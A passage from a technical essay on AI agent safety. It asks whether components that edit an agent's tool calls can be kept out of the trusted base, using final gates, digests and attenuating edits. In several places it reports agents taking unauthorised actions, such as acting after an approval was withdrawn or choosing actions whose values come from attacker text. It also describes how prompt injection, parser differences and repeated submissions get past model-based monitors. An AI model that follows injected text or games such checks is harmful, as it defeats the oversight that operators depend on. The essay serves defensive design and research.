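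Northgate sends a bill for 300 dollars. Someone tampers with it in transit, adding a false note in small print that Calder Press now collects Northgate's payments. The agent ignores the note and proposes paying Northgate 300 dollars. If the checker accepts the note as true, it can only hold up the payment if all it has is a veto, but it can send the money to Calder Press if it can edit the action. A program that tests payments against the list and the limit would let the edited payment through, because Calder Press is on the list.

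The new payee comes from the attacker's text. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, calls this kind of failure *authority laundering*, in which text that should serve only as evidence determines what a privileged action does. It is related to Hardy's confused deputy problem.

Checking the form of the result doesn't help, since "Calder Press" is as well-formed as "Northgate". A system that checked only whether each call had the right fields and types let values from untrusted text through in all 192 prepared cases.

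Santos-Grueiro also gave models a choice between an authorised action and an unauthorised one that took its values straight from text an attacker could write. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, chose the unauthorised action in 196 of 300 cases, and in 67 of 300 when the prompt explained the policy on each field. Models that run on their developers' servers chose it in 85 of 400 cases, and in none of 400 with the policy in the prompt. The models were proposing actions in these tests, but an editor that reads the same text has to make a similar choice.

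The best remedy is to keep hostile text in a bill away from the editor, for example by giving the editor only the policy, the payee and the amount. Hostile text can still reach it through the proposal, for instance if the agent copies a line of the bill into the memo. An editor that cleans memos has to read them, so the harness should accept only a new memo from it and keep the agent's payee and amount.

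Some edits need a fact from the document. In Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, one model reads the document but can pass on only specific values, such as a date or a file path. Fixed code validates each value and releases it for a single field. A separate writer fills in that field, seeing only trusted material and the values released for it. A path from an error log can then determine which file is edited, but not which tool is used or whether the action is marked as approved.

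The attacker can still choose among the values that pass. If the validator tests only whether a payee is on the company's list, it will accept Calder Press. The company would need a stricter test, such as whether the payee matches the purchase order.

Limiting an editor's inputs also has drawbacks. An editor that can't read the bill won't notice that the agent typed 30 dollars instead of 300. Splitting the work between a reader and a writer takes time. With hosted models, requests took between about 9 and 15 seconds on one benchmark. Someone also has to classify every field. Santos-Grueiro's policies covered 149 fields across 24 endpoints, such as file writes and API calls, and an audit initially found 18 problems with them, half of them serious.

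### The cleaned text means something else

When an editor changes a call's text, the effect depends on how the receiving program parses the new text. Web developers learned this from filters that delete forbidden patterns. In a file path, `../` moves up one folder, so a filter might delete it to keep a program inside its own folder. If the filter makes only one pass, it turns `....//keys.txt` into `../keys.txt`, because deleting the `../` in the middle joins the characters on either side into a new `../`.

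An HTML sanitizer removes scripts from content that users submit to a website. It parses the content into a tree, deletes anything dangerous and writes the tree out as text, which the browser then parses again. The second parse may produce a different tree. For example, the content of a `style` element is plain text in ordinary HTML, but a browser reads it as markup if the element is part of an SVG drawing. Attackers have used such differences to hide scripts in what the sanitizer treats as harmless text.

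An edit can also change a command's meaning without any attacker. Suppose an agent proposes `mv draft.txt final.txt archive/`, which moves two files into the folder `archive`. The agent isn't allowed to use that folder, so an editor deletes its name. Although the editor only deleted text, the remaining command, `mv draft.txt final.txt`, normally replaces the final version with the draft.

The safest response to a suspicious string is to reject it. If the company wants a repair, the editor should parse the command into data, change the data and write a new command from it. The parsed data for the `mv` command would list two sources and one destination, so ordinary code could detect that deleting the destination makes the move invalid.

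CXI applies the same idea just before execution. For a database query, the authorisation covers the parsed statement, its parameters and the role it runs under. For a shell command, trusted code builds the list of arguments, the environment and the working folder, and raw command text from an untrusted source never runs. This protects the company only if the checking code and the receiving program parse the data the same way, a condition that HTML sanitizers fail to meet.

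### A person approves one action and another runs

If an editor changes a call after a person has approved it, the call that runs is one the person never saw. For example, the manager approves a payment of 300 dollars to Northgate, but the editor changes the recipient and the money goes to Calder Press.

Deployed products have had similar mismatches for other reasons. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for faults that the developers have since fixed. In 12 of them, the action went beyond the approval from the start, while in the other five, something changed after the approval. The table gives some examples.

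| Product | What the approval covered | What ran |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | A command shown to the user | The command with hidden arguments |
| OpenClaw | A command shown to the user | A different program |
| OpenClaw | `sh ./script.sh` | The same script with new contents |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer | The transfer on another machine |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name |

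Agent frameworks differ in how closely they link an approval to a specific call. LangChain's approval software matches approvals to waiting calls by position, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, so an approval shouldn't carry over to edited arguments.

CXI uses a fingerprint that covers much more than the arguments. Such a fingerprint, called a *digest*, is a short code computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code. CXI first puts the action into a standard form and records it in a manifest. The manifest covers the operation, its protected values and content, the account it runs under, the version of the policy, the state of the affected files or records, and a number that the system uses only once. For a manifest $m$, the gate then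 requires three authorisations:

$$\text{Admit}(m) \Rightarrow \text{Fields}(m) \wedge \text{Effects}(m) \wedge \text{Invoke}(m).$$

$\text{Fields}(m)$ means every protected value, such as the payee, comes from a source with the authority to set it. $\text{Effects}(m)$ means any content the tool will interpret, such as a code patch, has exactly the effect that trusted code authorised. $\text{Invoke}(m)$ means the action is allowed to happen now, which rules out, for example, an unauthorised retry. The call runs only after the gate has used up a single-use permission tied to the manifest's digest.

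If an editor changes the payee after these checks, the digest changes and the call fails. An approved patch also fails if someone applies it, unchanged, to a different version of the code. Every edit therefore has to come before the checks, and the edited call needs its own authorisations. This means a hook can't insert a password just before the tool runs. Instead, the approval could name the account, and the payment program could fetch the password itself.

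Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 episodes in which models worked on code repositories, and saw no unauthorised value, effect or call get through. The models completed 231 of the tasks safely. In 73 episodes the system couldn't parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change was not authorised, and in 35 an authorised action ran but didn't accomplish the task. In a separate test, CXI stopped all 20 attacks, while three simpler designs stopped 8, 10 and 12.

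The tests found no unauthorised actions, but they count an action as unauthorised only if it breaks the rules that the gate enforces, so the result shows only that the software applied its rules in these cases. The guarantee holds only if every route to a side effect passes through the gate, the policy classifies each field correctly, the validators, tools and host software work properly, and the approval records are right.

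An approval record can be accurate without showing what the person saw. A digest of the full command would cover Cursor's hidden arguments, even though they didn't appear on the user's screen. The harness should therefore build the approval prompt from the same manifest that will run, and show everything that matters in it.

The gate must also match the whole action to one approval. Suppose the manager has approved $300 for Northgate and $500 for Calder Press, and an editor changes the first payment to $500 for Northgate. A gate that checks the payee and the amount separately finds an approval for each, and allows a payment that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro describes a similar problem in which a support-ticket system combines a valid approval for an old version of a ticket with a revoked approval for the current one. The remedy is to require one complete approval that is still valid when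 the action takes effect. If that approval also specifies the contents of any script, the gate will catch a script that someone rewrote after it was approved.

### The agent plans from a false picture

Suppose the editor lowers the 900-dollar payment to 500, and the payment program returns only "payment sent". The agent marks the bill as paid, although the company still owes Northgate 400 dollars. If the program also returns the amount, the agent may notice the shortfall and propose the 900-dollar payment again. The editor lowers that payment to 500 too, so Northgate receives 1,000 dollars for a 900-dollar bill, even though each payment is within the limit.

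LangChain's developer guide *Human in the loop* advises people to make conservative changes when they edit a tool's arguments. After a large change, the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected. According to HexDocs' *User Input*, which documents how to use Claude Code from the programming language Elixir, when a developer's code edits a call, the agent sees the result but isn't told that the call was changed.

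Santos-Grueiro's experiments with withdrawn approvals suggest that telling the agent would help a lot. The agents' instructions permitted a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each task, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete but the action unauthorised. Each figure is out of 36 runs unless the table gives another total. (The totals for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs that Anthropic's service refused to process.)

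| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The status tool made a large difference only to GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models used it in at most half of their runs. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could arrive. An edit differs from a withdrawn approval, so the benefit may not be the same size, but in both cases the agent is acting on outdated information.

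The harness should report every edit in the tool's result, giving the proposed call, the call that ran and the name of the rule behind the change. It can find the differences by comparing the two calls, so the editor doesn't need to describe them. If the editor wrote the report in its own words, it could use them to steer the agent's next proposal.

### The log names the wrong author

When a reviewer edits a call, LangChain's approval software writes the edit into the agent's own message. In its test code, reproduced by Supermodel Tools, a simulated reviewer changes the arguments of two calls, and the test passes only if the agent's message contains the new arguments. The agent would then appear to have proposed the edited call itself, both to the agent when it next reads the conversation and to anyone investigating from that conversation alone. The software labels the messages it writes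 when a reviewer rejects a call or answers in place of the tool, but it doesn't label a tool's output after an edit.

If the company kept its records this way and the editor redirected Northgate's 300 dollars, the log would wrongly show that the agent chose Calder Press. Engineers might spend weeks correcting the agent while the editor went on redirecting payments. The log could also make the agent look better than it is. If the agent repeatedly proposed 900 dollars and the editor lowered the amount each time, the log would contain only payments within the limit. The company might then decide that it no longer needed the editor.

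The remedy is to log both versions of every edited call, along with the editor's name and version and the reason for the change. The editor should also have its own identity, such as a separate key for signing its edits, so that the company can trace changes to it and switch it off without stopping the agent. When an edit removes private data, such as the telephone number in the memo, the log still contains that data. The company can keep the originals in a separate store that few people can open.

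A log may correctly identify the editor without revealing the attacker's influence. For example, small print in a bill could lead the editor to pick Calder Press from the company's own list, so the bill determines the choice even though the name comes from a trusted source. Santos-Grueiro therefore has CXI track what may have influenced each value as well as where its characters came from. It is hard to tell which part of the input influenced a language model, so the record has to include everything the model could see, and it is much more useful when the editor has few inputs.

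### Recognising which calls need an edit

An editor also has to recognise which calls need changing, and many language models are bad at this. In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guard models on more than 1,000 records of agents using tools. They started with records in which the agent had done its task correctly, then added faults at particular steps. The faults included a hostile instruction in a tool's output, a secret key passed to a weather tool, and an invented value for an argument.

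When asked only whether a record was safe, the models scored between about 46 and 63 per cent. The measure gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, so guessing would score 50. General-purpose models tended to flag too many safe records. When given no definitions of the risks, GPT-5 mini caught 86 per cent of the unsafe records but also flagged 83 per cent of the safe ones. Specialised guards tended to miss unsafe records. An eight-billion-parameter Llama guard passed almost all the safe records but caught only 19 per cent of the unsafe ones.

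Some models did better when asked a more specific question. Qwen3-14B scored about 48 per cent when it had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and 84 per cent, the best result in the study, when it had to choose between "benign" and four kinds of risk. Other Qwen3 models also improved, but the closed models from OpenAI and Google hardly did.

Chen and colleagues found that the scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a model's skill at handling structured data, but almost none with its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. A model's record of refusing harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will check tool calls.

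These results probably understate what the best checkers can do. The study didn't include the leading companies' most capable models, and some of the faults it tested for are mild, such as a tool description that no longer gives an argument's type. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms in the company's own tests, though on different data.

*TraceSafe* also measures only detection, without having the models rewrite any calls. False alarms matter more when the checker can edit. If a checker that can only veto wrongly flags a payment, it delays the payment, but an editor may change it. An editor with GPT-5 mini's false alarm rate could rewrite about five of every six calls that needed no change, and a detection test doesn't measure how many of those calls it would spoil.

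## Does checking the edited action again keep the editor out of the trusted base?

A company can tolerate a faulty editor if something catches the bad edits before they reach the payment program. A *final gate* can do this. It is a veto-only checker, placed after the editor, that approves or blocks the exact call that will run. If nothing can change the call after the gate approves it, the payment policy holds even if the editor is buggy or controlled by an attacker. For a written policy, this is a sound answer to the argument that every editor belongs in the trusted base, but its conditions are hard to meet.

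### The proof and its conditions

Let $e = C(p, x)$ be the call that the editor returns, and let $s$ be the current state of the company's records, such as its list of payees and the day's spending so far. The gate reads $e$ and $s$, then allows the call or refuses it. The proof needs three conditions:

1. *Complete mediation.* A call runs only if the gate allowed that exact call, and the records behind the decision are still the same when it runs.
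2. *A correct gate.* If the gate allows $e$ in state $s$, then running $e$ in that state doesn't break the policy.
3. *No side effects.* The editor can affect the world only through the call it returns.

If a call runs, the gate allowed it (first condition), so it doesn't break the policy (second condition). The editor has no other way to break the policy (third condition). If the policy depends on earlier calls, as a daily spending limit does, the same reasoning applies to each call in turn, because each call the gate allows keeps a compliant history compliant.

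The proof assumes nothing about how the editor chooses $e$, so the editor can stay outside the trusted base, although the gate must be inside it. This gives soundness in the sense of enforcement theory, but only for safety properties, because the gate can only refuse actions. If the company wants a ledger entry after every payment, the editor may add the entries, but the gate can't force it to.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If the editor can write to the file that holds the day's spending, it can reset the total to zero, and a correct gate will then allow payments far over the daily limit. An editor with its own tools may not need the gate's approval. In a test, for instance, OpenAI's reviewing model Guardian cancelled uncommitted database changes through a connection it had for investigating requests. If the rule is that no customer's telephone number leaves the company, an editor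 that runs on another company's servers breaks it by reading the memo.

### Kubernetes edits first and validates last

Kubernetes, software for running programs on a cluster of machines, has this order built in. A request to create or change an object in the cluster can pass through *admission webhooks*, which are checkers that the cluster's operators or outside vendors supply. Mutating webhooks can edit the request, while validating webhooks can only accept or reject it. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, all mutating webhooks finish before any validating webhook runs.

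Mutating webhooks run one after another in no stable order, so a later one can overwrite what an earlier one wrote. In the guide's example, a webhook sets `restartPolicy: Always` on certain containers (packaged programs), and a validating webhook confirms at the end that the setting is still there. Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel, so no hook can be placed last to make such a check.

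Kubernetes may also call the same mutating webhook more than once for a single request, so the guide advises developers to make each one *idempotent*, meaning that running it again on its own output changes nothing. For example, an idempotent webhook might add a helper container only if none with that name exists. If it instead put the current time in the container's name, it might add several. The webhooks also have to be idempotent as a group. In a payment system, an editor that lowers any amount above 500 dollars to 500 is safe to repeat, but one that takes ten per cent off every bill would deduct more each time. A gate that checks only the limit would allow the result.

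A final gate also changes what should happen when an editor crashes. By default, Kubernetes rejects a request if a webhook fails, so a broken mutating webhook can block requests that needed no editing. Kubernetes recommends letting mutating webhooks "fail open", so that the request continues without the edit, and using a validating check to enforce the policy on the final state. If the company's memo editor crashed, the memo would reach the gate with the telephone number still in it, and the gate would refuse the payment. This works only if the gate has a rule against telephone numbers and calls are blocked when the gate itself fails.

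The guide's advice on side effects matches the third condition of the proof. A webhook should change only the request it receives. If it makes other changes, they may remain even after a validating webhook rejects the request. For example, if an editor marked Northgate's bill as paid and the gate then refused the payment, the company's records would be wrong.

Kubernetes also tells operators to limit who can edit the configuration of mutating webhooks and who can reach the part of the cluster where a webhook's server runs. These precautions are still needed with validation, because a validating webhook tests only what its rules mention. Adding helper containers is a normal use of mutating webhooks, and a malicious webhook could add a container that copies data out of the cluster. If no rule restricts which containers a program may include, the request passes validation.

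The guide also sensibly recommends excluding the cluster's own system components from webhooks, since a faulty webhook could stop the cluster from repairing itself. But if operators exclude them from the validating webhooks too, the first condition no longer holds for those components.

### Small verifiers for untrusted rewriters

The same idea appeared earlier in software that rewrites programs. By the early 1990s, databases and publishing programs could load extensions from other companies, and a faulty extension could corrupt the whole program's memory. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, confined each extension to its own region of memory by changing its machine code. Before each instruction that might write or jump outside the region, a modified compiler inserted two instructions that replaced the upper part of the address with the region's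 number. This slowed programs by about four per cent on average.

A separate verifier checked the code when the program loaded it and rejected any code it couldn't confirm was confined. The verifier had to be designed for the compiler's method, but it didn't rely on the compiler to apply that method correctly. Verification was difficult because a program can jump into the middle of a sequence of instructions and skip a check. Wahbe and colleagues solved this by reserving a few of the processor's registers for the corrected addresses, so even a jump past the first inserted instruction couldn't produce an address outside the region.

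Even with a correct verifier, their method protects the rest of the program but not the extension's own data. If an extension tries to write outside its region, the inserted instructions redirect the write to an address inside it, which may damage the extension's data without causing an error. They also describe a version that tests the address and stops with an error if it is wrong. This version needs four inserted instructions instead of two, but it shows the developer where the fault is. It also protects the rest of the program, without substituting an address that may be wrong.

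Google's *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) used a similar design to run machine code from websites inside a browser. It kept the compilation tools outside the trusted base and relied on a validator with fewer than 600 statements of C. The validator could be this small because the code had to follow strict rules. On x86 processors, the same bytes can represent different instructions depending on where the processor starts reading. The rules therefore forbade instructions that crossed certain boundaries and required every jump to land on an instruction the validator had examined, so that the validator and the processor read the same instructions. The final check on an agent's action must likewise interpret the action the same way as the system that executes it, which is easier to achieve for a structured payment than for a line of shell text.

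Even a small gate can have bugs. Google's contest to find flaws in Native Client revealed bugs in early versions of the validator that attackers could have exploited. In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues described a replacement validator that they proved correct against a formal model of the processor. It is mostly automatically generated tables, with a few tens of lines of trusted C code to run them. It checks about a million instructions per second, whereas an earlier proved verifier for another kind of processor took about two and a half hours to check 300 instructions.

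The researchers also found mistakes in their own model while working on the proof. At first they couldn't prove that each sequence of bytes has only one meaning, because they had miscopied one bit for a rarely used form of an instruction. The proof still depends on the model matching real processors, so they also tested the model against existing processors.

Some policies depend on what a program has done so far. For example, a policy might require a program to open a web page before reading it, and let it read each opened page at most three times. To enforce such a policy, a rewriter can insert checks throughout the program so that it monitors itself. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider wrote in *Certified In-lined Reference Monitoring on .NET* (2006) that these rewriters tend to be large and complex, and that systems usually trusted them anyway. In their system, Mobile, the rewriter also adds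 annotations that track what the program may have done at each point. A simpler type-checker uses these annotations to confirm that the inserted checks enforce the policy, and rejects the program if the checks don't.

Because of the annotations, the type-checker only has to verify the rewriter's argument that the program is safe, which is easier than finding one. If the annotations are false, the type-checker rejects the program. An agent's editor could similarly attach the number of the purchase order that justifies a payment, and the gate could look up the order for itself. Hamlen and colleagues add that checking is worthwhile even if the rewriter is as small as the type-checker, because a bad program gets through only if both fail.

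### When the gate can't just refuse

These verifiers can safely refuse to load a program, but an aircraft in flight or a moving car always needs a next command. Engineers have long used the *Simplex* architecture for such systems. An unverified advanced controller normally steers, and a decision module switches to a simpler baseline controller when the advanced one might soon cause a safety violation. Both the decision module and the baseline controller are in the trusted base, so engineers have to prove that the baseline controller is safe, which can be very difficult.

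Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the baseline controller from the trusted base by checking its output as well. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery.) At each moment, the system goes through these steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
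2. The baseline controller writes a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should bring the system to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. For a car, the sequence might pull over and stop.
3. The decision module predicts the effects of the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it in place of the previous one. If it's unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the module keeps the previous one.
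4. The system runs the next command in the stored sequence.

The safety proof requires the system to start with a stored sequence of commands that is permanently safe. The decision module replaces a safe sequence only with another safe sequence, and the rest of a safe sequence stays safe after its first command has run. So the next command always comes from a safe sequence, whatever the two controllers produce.

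In one simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16 aircraft caused a collision when they ran without the decision module. With the module, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

The decision module writes no commands of its own, but unlike an ordinary veto-only checker, it continues a plan it approved earlier when it rejects a new one. An agent could use a similar arrangement for work that is dangerous to leave half done. For example, before the agent moves records from one database to another, the gate might require and check a plan for restoring the originals.

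The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system, because the decision module has to predict what each sequence will do. Engineers have such models for aircraft, but not for every shell command. A correct decision module might also reject every new plan, so safety alone doesn't make the system useful. Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: the advanced controller always leaves a safe way out, the baseline controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

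### An editor that proves its own repairs

*LEANGUARD* applies this approach to agents, with a gate whose decision procedure its developers proved correct in Lean, and an experimental editor that must prove each repair. The gate decides on a context $c$, which consists of the proposed call, facts from the real records and the history of earlier events. Its rules are of three kinds. A permit makes an action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid blocks the action outright. The admission rule is

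$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{q \in \text{Permits}} q(c) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{r \in \text{Requirements}} r(c) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{f \in \text{Forbids}} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{ErrorFree}(c).$$

In words, at least one applicable permit must hold, every applicable requirement must hold, no applicable forbid may hold, and the evaluation must finish without errors. The company could have a permit for `pay_invoice` and requirements that the payee be on the list and that the amount be between 1 and 500 dollars. The 900-dollar payment to Northgate would fail the second requirement. If the list of payees failed to load, the gate would refuse every payment.

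Rules can also depend on earlier actions, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. To keep its history accurate, the gate records each approved call before the tool runs. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether a payment went through, the agent still can't repeat a single-use payment.

The proof shows that every call the gate allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. As with any final gate, the guarantee holds only if the facts about the records are accurate and every call that matters goes through the gate.

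When the gate refuses a call, the editor searches a limited set of alternatives. Let $a$ be the call's original arguments, $K$ a finite set of candidate arguments, and $c(a')$ the same context with $a'$ in place of $a$. The editor looks for a repair that satisfies

$$\exists a' \in K:\; \text{EditOK}(a, a') \;\wedge\; D(c(a')) = \text{allow}.$$

$\text{EditOK}$ is a relation between the old and new arguments that is meant to hold only when the change respects what the user wanted. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units, with 60 already used, and the agent proposes spending 70 more. The editor can lower the 70 to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. It tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first call it can prove the policy admits. Lean's own proof checker confirms the proof. The repaired call must still pass through the ordinary gate, because the repair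 may become invalid when the records change.

The researchers tested *LEANGUARD* with five Qwen models on 278 tasks, in which agents handled requests from simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids. With it, they carried out none, as the proof predicts.

A later test of repair replayed the recorded refusals. Of 1,613 refusals, only 252 had a cause that different argument values could fix. Most of the others needed a different tool, an earlier step such as identifying the customer, or the customer's approval. In 344 cases, no call was appropriate. The editor found a provable repair for 88 of the 252 fixable refusals (35 per cent), or about five per cent of all refusals. The median time was two milliseconds.

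The repairs also covered a narrow range. In 64 of the 88, the editor sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and in 18 it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

The runtime does not yet call the editor, so no agent received a repair and the test can't show whether repairs help agents finish their work. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the repairs were often correct, but an agent that finds the correct call may also be better at the rest of the task.

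The researchers did test feedback during live runs. Some agents learned only that their call had not run, while others also learned which rule it had broken and received a hint. The table gives the totals for all five models.

| Result | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | None | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions later carried out correctly | None | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

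Feedback reduced repeated attempts and helped agents meet the missing requirements. Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with a bare refusal, although the overall gain of two percentage points could be due to chance. The success rate of the fifth model, the largest, fell from 75.9 to 71.2 per cent. Feedback probably wasn't the cause, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model completed with bare refusals but not with feedback, the feedback run contained no refusal, so the model received no feedback.

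These results cover two of the three conditions needed for a fair test of editing. The third would be live runs with proved repairs added.

### A correct gate can approve the wrong payment

The company's gate allows a payment of 500 dollars to any of its 200 payees, so it would approve an edit that sent Northgate's money to Calder Press. The gate keeps the editor out of the trusted base for the payment policy, but the company still has to trust the editor if it wants to be sure of paying the bills it meant to pay.

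The agent could already send money to the wrong payee, but adding an editor means either component can cause this error on its own. If the agent chooses the wrong payee in one payment in 100 and the editor independently introduces an error in one in 100, about two payments in 100 go wrong. The editor reduces errors only if it corrects more than it introduces. The company can measure this on past bills, but the gate's proof doesn't establish it.

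A stricter policy allows the editor fewer changes. The company could require each payment to match an open purchase order, so that only a few of the 100,000 permitted combinations of payee and amount would pass on a given day. It could also have the gate compare the edited call with the original proposal and accept only certain kinds of change. But the company can't write a rule for everything it wants. If it asks for leaflets from a printer that does good work, a list of payees doesn't show which printer that is.

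Someone has to define $\text{EditOK}$, so it doesn't remove this problem. A proof that an edit satisfies $\text{EditOK}$ doesn't show that $\text{EditOK}$ describes what the user wanted. A customer who asked for a refund on a gift card might not want the money on the original credit card, even if the shop's rules allow only that. In another of the proved repairs, an agent had requested payment of a telephone bill that wasn't overdue, and the editor substituted the customer's overdue bill. This was probably helpful, but if the company's editor could swap bills in the same way, it could choose whom to pay.

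A formal policy may not cover all of the written policy it came from. *LEANGUARD* formalises only the rules that a check on tool calls can enforce. In the runs with feedback, a language model acting as judge found violations of the written policy in 6.5 per cent of the episodes, although every call in them had passed the gate. Without the guard, the figure was 9.7 per cent. Some of the judge's findings were mistakes, but others concerned rules that the formal policy left out, such as limits on how much extra data a customer may buy.

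The gate also examines only tool calls, so harmful text can bypass it. In a second set of tests, which used prompt injections, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, and the gate admitted no calls that changed records in any of them. The harm came from what the agents told people, such as the wrong amount for a bill. If an editor can change the agent's messages as well as its calls, the company needs a gate for the messages too.

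Stricter rules can also prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. In those tests, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. But the agents had no permission to change records, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. For telephone-company tasks, which seldom require such changes, the agents' success rate stayed at about 75 per cent. The gate also refused 2,728 shell commands because it couldn't determine what they would do.

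### When the gate is a language model

A company might want a language model as its gate, because a model can consider what the user meant as well as the written rules. But then nobody can prove the second condition, that the gate is correct. The chance of a bad call getting through is

$$P(\text{bad call runs}) = P(\text{bad edit}) \times P(\text{gate allows it} \mid \text{bad edit}).$$

The second factor measures how often the gate approves this editor's bad edits, which may be far more often than it approves bad calls in general. Suppose the editor makes one bad edit in 100 and the gate misses one bad call in 100 on a standard test. If their errors are independent, one call in 10,000 goes wrong. But if both are copies of the same model and read the same forged note about Calder Press, the gate may accept the note for the same reason the editor did. If it approves half of the editor's bad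 edits, one call in 200 goes wrong, 50 times as many. Tri-Guard has this risk because the same model suggests a revision and then checks it.

Repeated attempts also weaken a gate that uses a model, because the model may give different answers to the same call and records. If it wrongly approves a particular payment 1 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, an editor that submits the payment 50 times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting it through. Fixed code gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting a rejected payment with the same records gains nothing.

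The tests of *LEANGUARD* illustrate two problems that can arise when a model makes or supports such decisions. The model used as a judge read the conversations but not all the records that the gate used. It objected to 18 activations of telephone roaming, which the gate had allowed because the records showed that the customer's line was abroad. If the judge had been the gate, it would have blocked legitimate requests. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it sometimes graded its own work.

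In the other example, a separate model call stood in for the screen on which a customer confirms an action, and its output went to the gate as evidence. In at least one case, it produced an approval that left out the customer's limit on the payment. The gate applied its rules correctly to this false evidence and allowed the action. A model that provides the facts for a gate's decision is therefore part of the trusted base, even if the gate is fixed code.

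A company that wants a model's judgment can use the model as an additional veto and run a fixed-code check after it. The model might catch a payment to Calder Press that the fixed rules would allow, and the fixed code still blocks anything forbidden that the model approves. The model's errors will overlap less with the editor's if the two are different models and the checking model doesn't read the bill's text. The company should measure how much protection the checking model adds by testing it on bad edits from the company's own editor, including edits made after an attacker has planted text in a bill.

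## Can edits be restricted so that they add no authority?

A final gate that checks only whether a payment follows the payment policy would approve an edit that sent Northgate's money to Calder Press. The gate could catch this edit if it also compared the edited payment with the agent's proposal and accepted only changes that made the payment do less. The editor could then lower the amount or cancel the payment, but it couldn't pick a new payee.

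### Edits that only take away

An *attenuating edit* is one whose result can do nothing that the original proposal couldn't do. Let $E(a, s)$ be the set of effects that a call $a$ could have when the company's records are in state $s$. The gate accepts an edit from $a$ to $a'$ only if

$$E(a', s) \subseteq E(a, s).$$

This rule ranks some calls against each other. Paying Northgate 500 dollars ranks below paying it 900, and doing nothing ranks below every call. Paying Calder Press ranks neither above nor below paying Northgate, so the gate rejects an edit that replaces either payment with the other.

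When a policy is a list of forbidden effects, an editor under this restriction can do no more damage than a veto-only checker. The edited call's effects are all among the proposal's, so if the proposal has no forbidden effects, neither does the edited call. A forbidden effect can therefore occur only if the agent proposes it and the checker lets it through.

An edit can meet this restriction and still leave a bad action. If a hijacked agent proposes paying 9,000 dollars to Halden Trading, reducing the payment to 400 dollars is an attenuating edit, but the policy may forbid the smaller payment too. The gate therefore still has to test the edited action against the policy.

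Someone also has to decide what counts as an effect. If the original call's effect is that Northgate receives exactly 900 dollars, paying 500 has a different effect, and the gate would reject it. The company could count each dollar as a separate effect, so that paying 500 has some of the effects of paying 900. But a gate that only counts dollars would also let the editor split the bill into payments of 500 and 400, so the order has to count payments as well as dollars.

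The person who writes the ordering has to know the tool, because each argument needs its own rule. Lowering a number usually reduces what a call does, but if a call deletes backups older than `keep_days`, lowering it from 90 to 30 deletes more. Free text has no usable ordering, since deleting the word "not" from a message can reverse its meaning. For a shell command, nobody can list all the possible effects.

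Once the order exists, fixed code can compare the agent's proposed call with the edited one. The harness must give that code the agent's proposal directly, because a compromised editor could supply a false copy. The order and the comparison code both become part of the trusted base, and the editor must not be able to change either.

The rule also forbids many useful repairs. Anthropic's example hook redirects file writes to a sandbox, so the edited call writes to a file that the original call would not have written to. *LEANGUARD*'s relation $\text{EditOK}$ can be more permissive. Most of the repairs that its editor proved were changes to where a refund went or how the customer paid, which an attenuating edit can't make.

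### Credentials that can only get weaker

Cloud computing already has a credential that its holder can weaken but not strengthen. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that a service issues and that anyone holding it can use, like the cookie that keeps a person logged in to a website. Unlike an ordinary cookie, a macaroon has a list of conditions, called caveats, and the service carries out a request only if every caveat holds for it.

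In the paper's example, a storage service gives an online forum a macaroon for reading and writing blocks 100 to 500 until a certain date. The forum wants to let one user read block 235, so it adds caveats that limit the macaroon to reading that block, then passes it to the user. The forum doesn't need to contact the storage service to do this.

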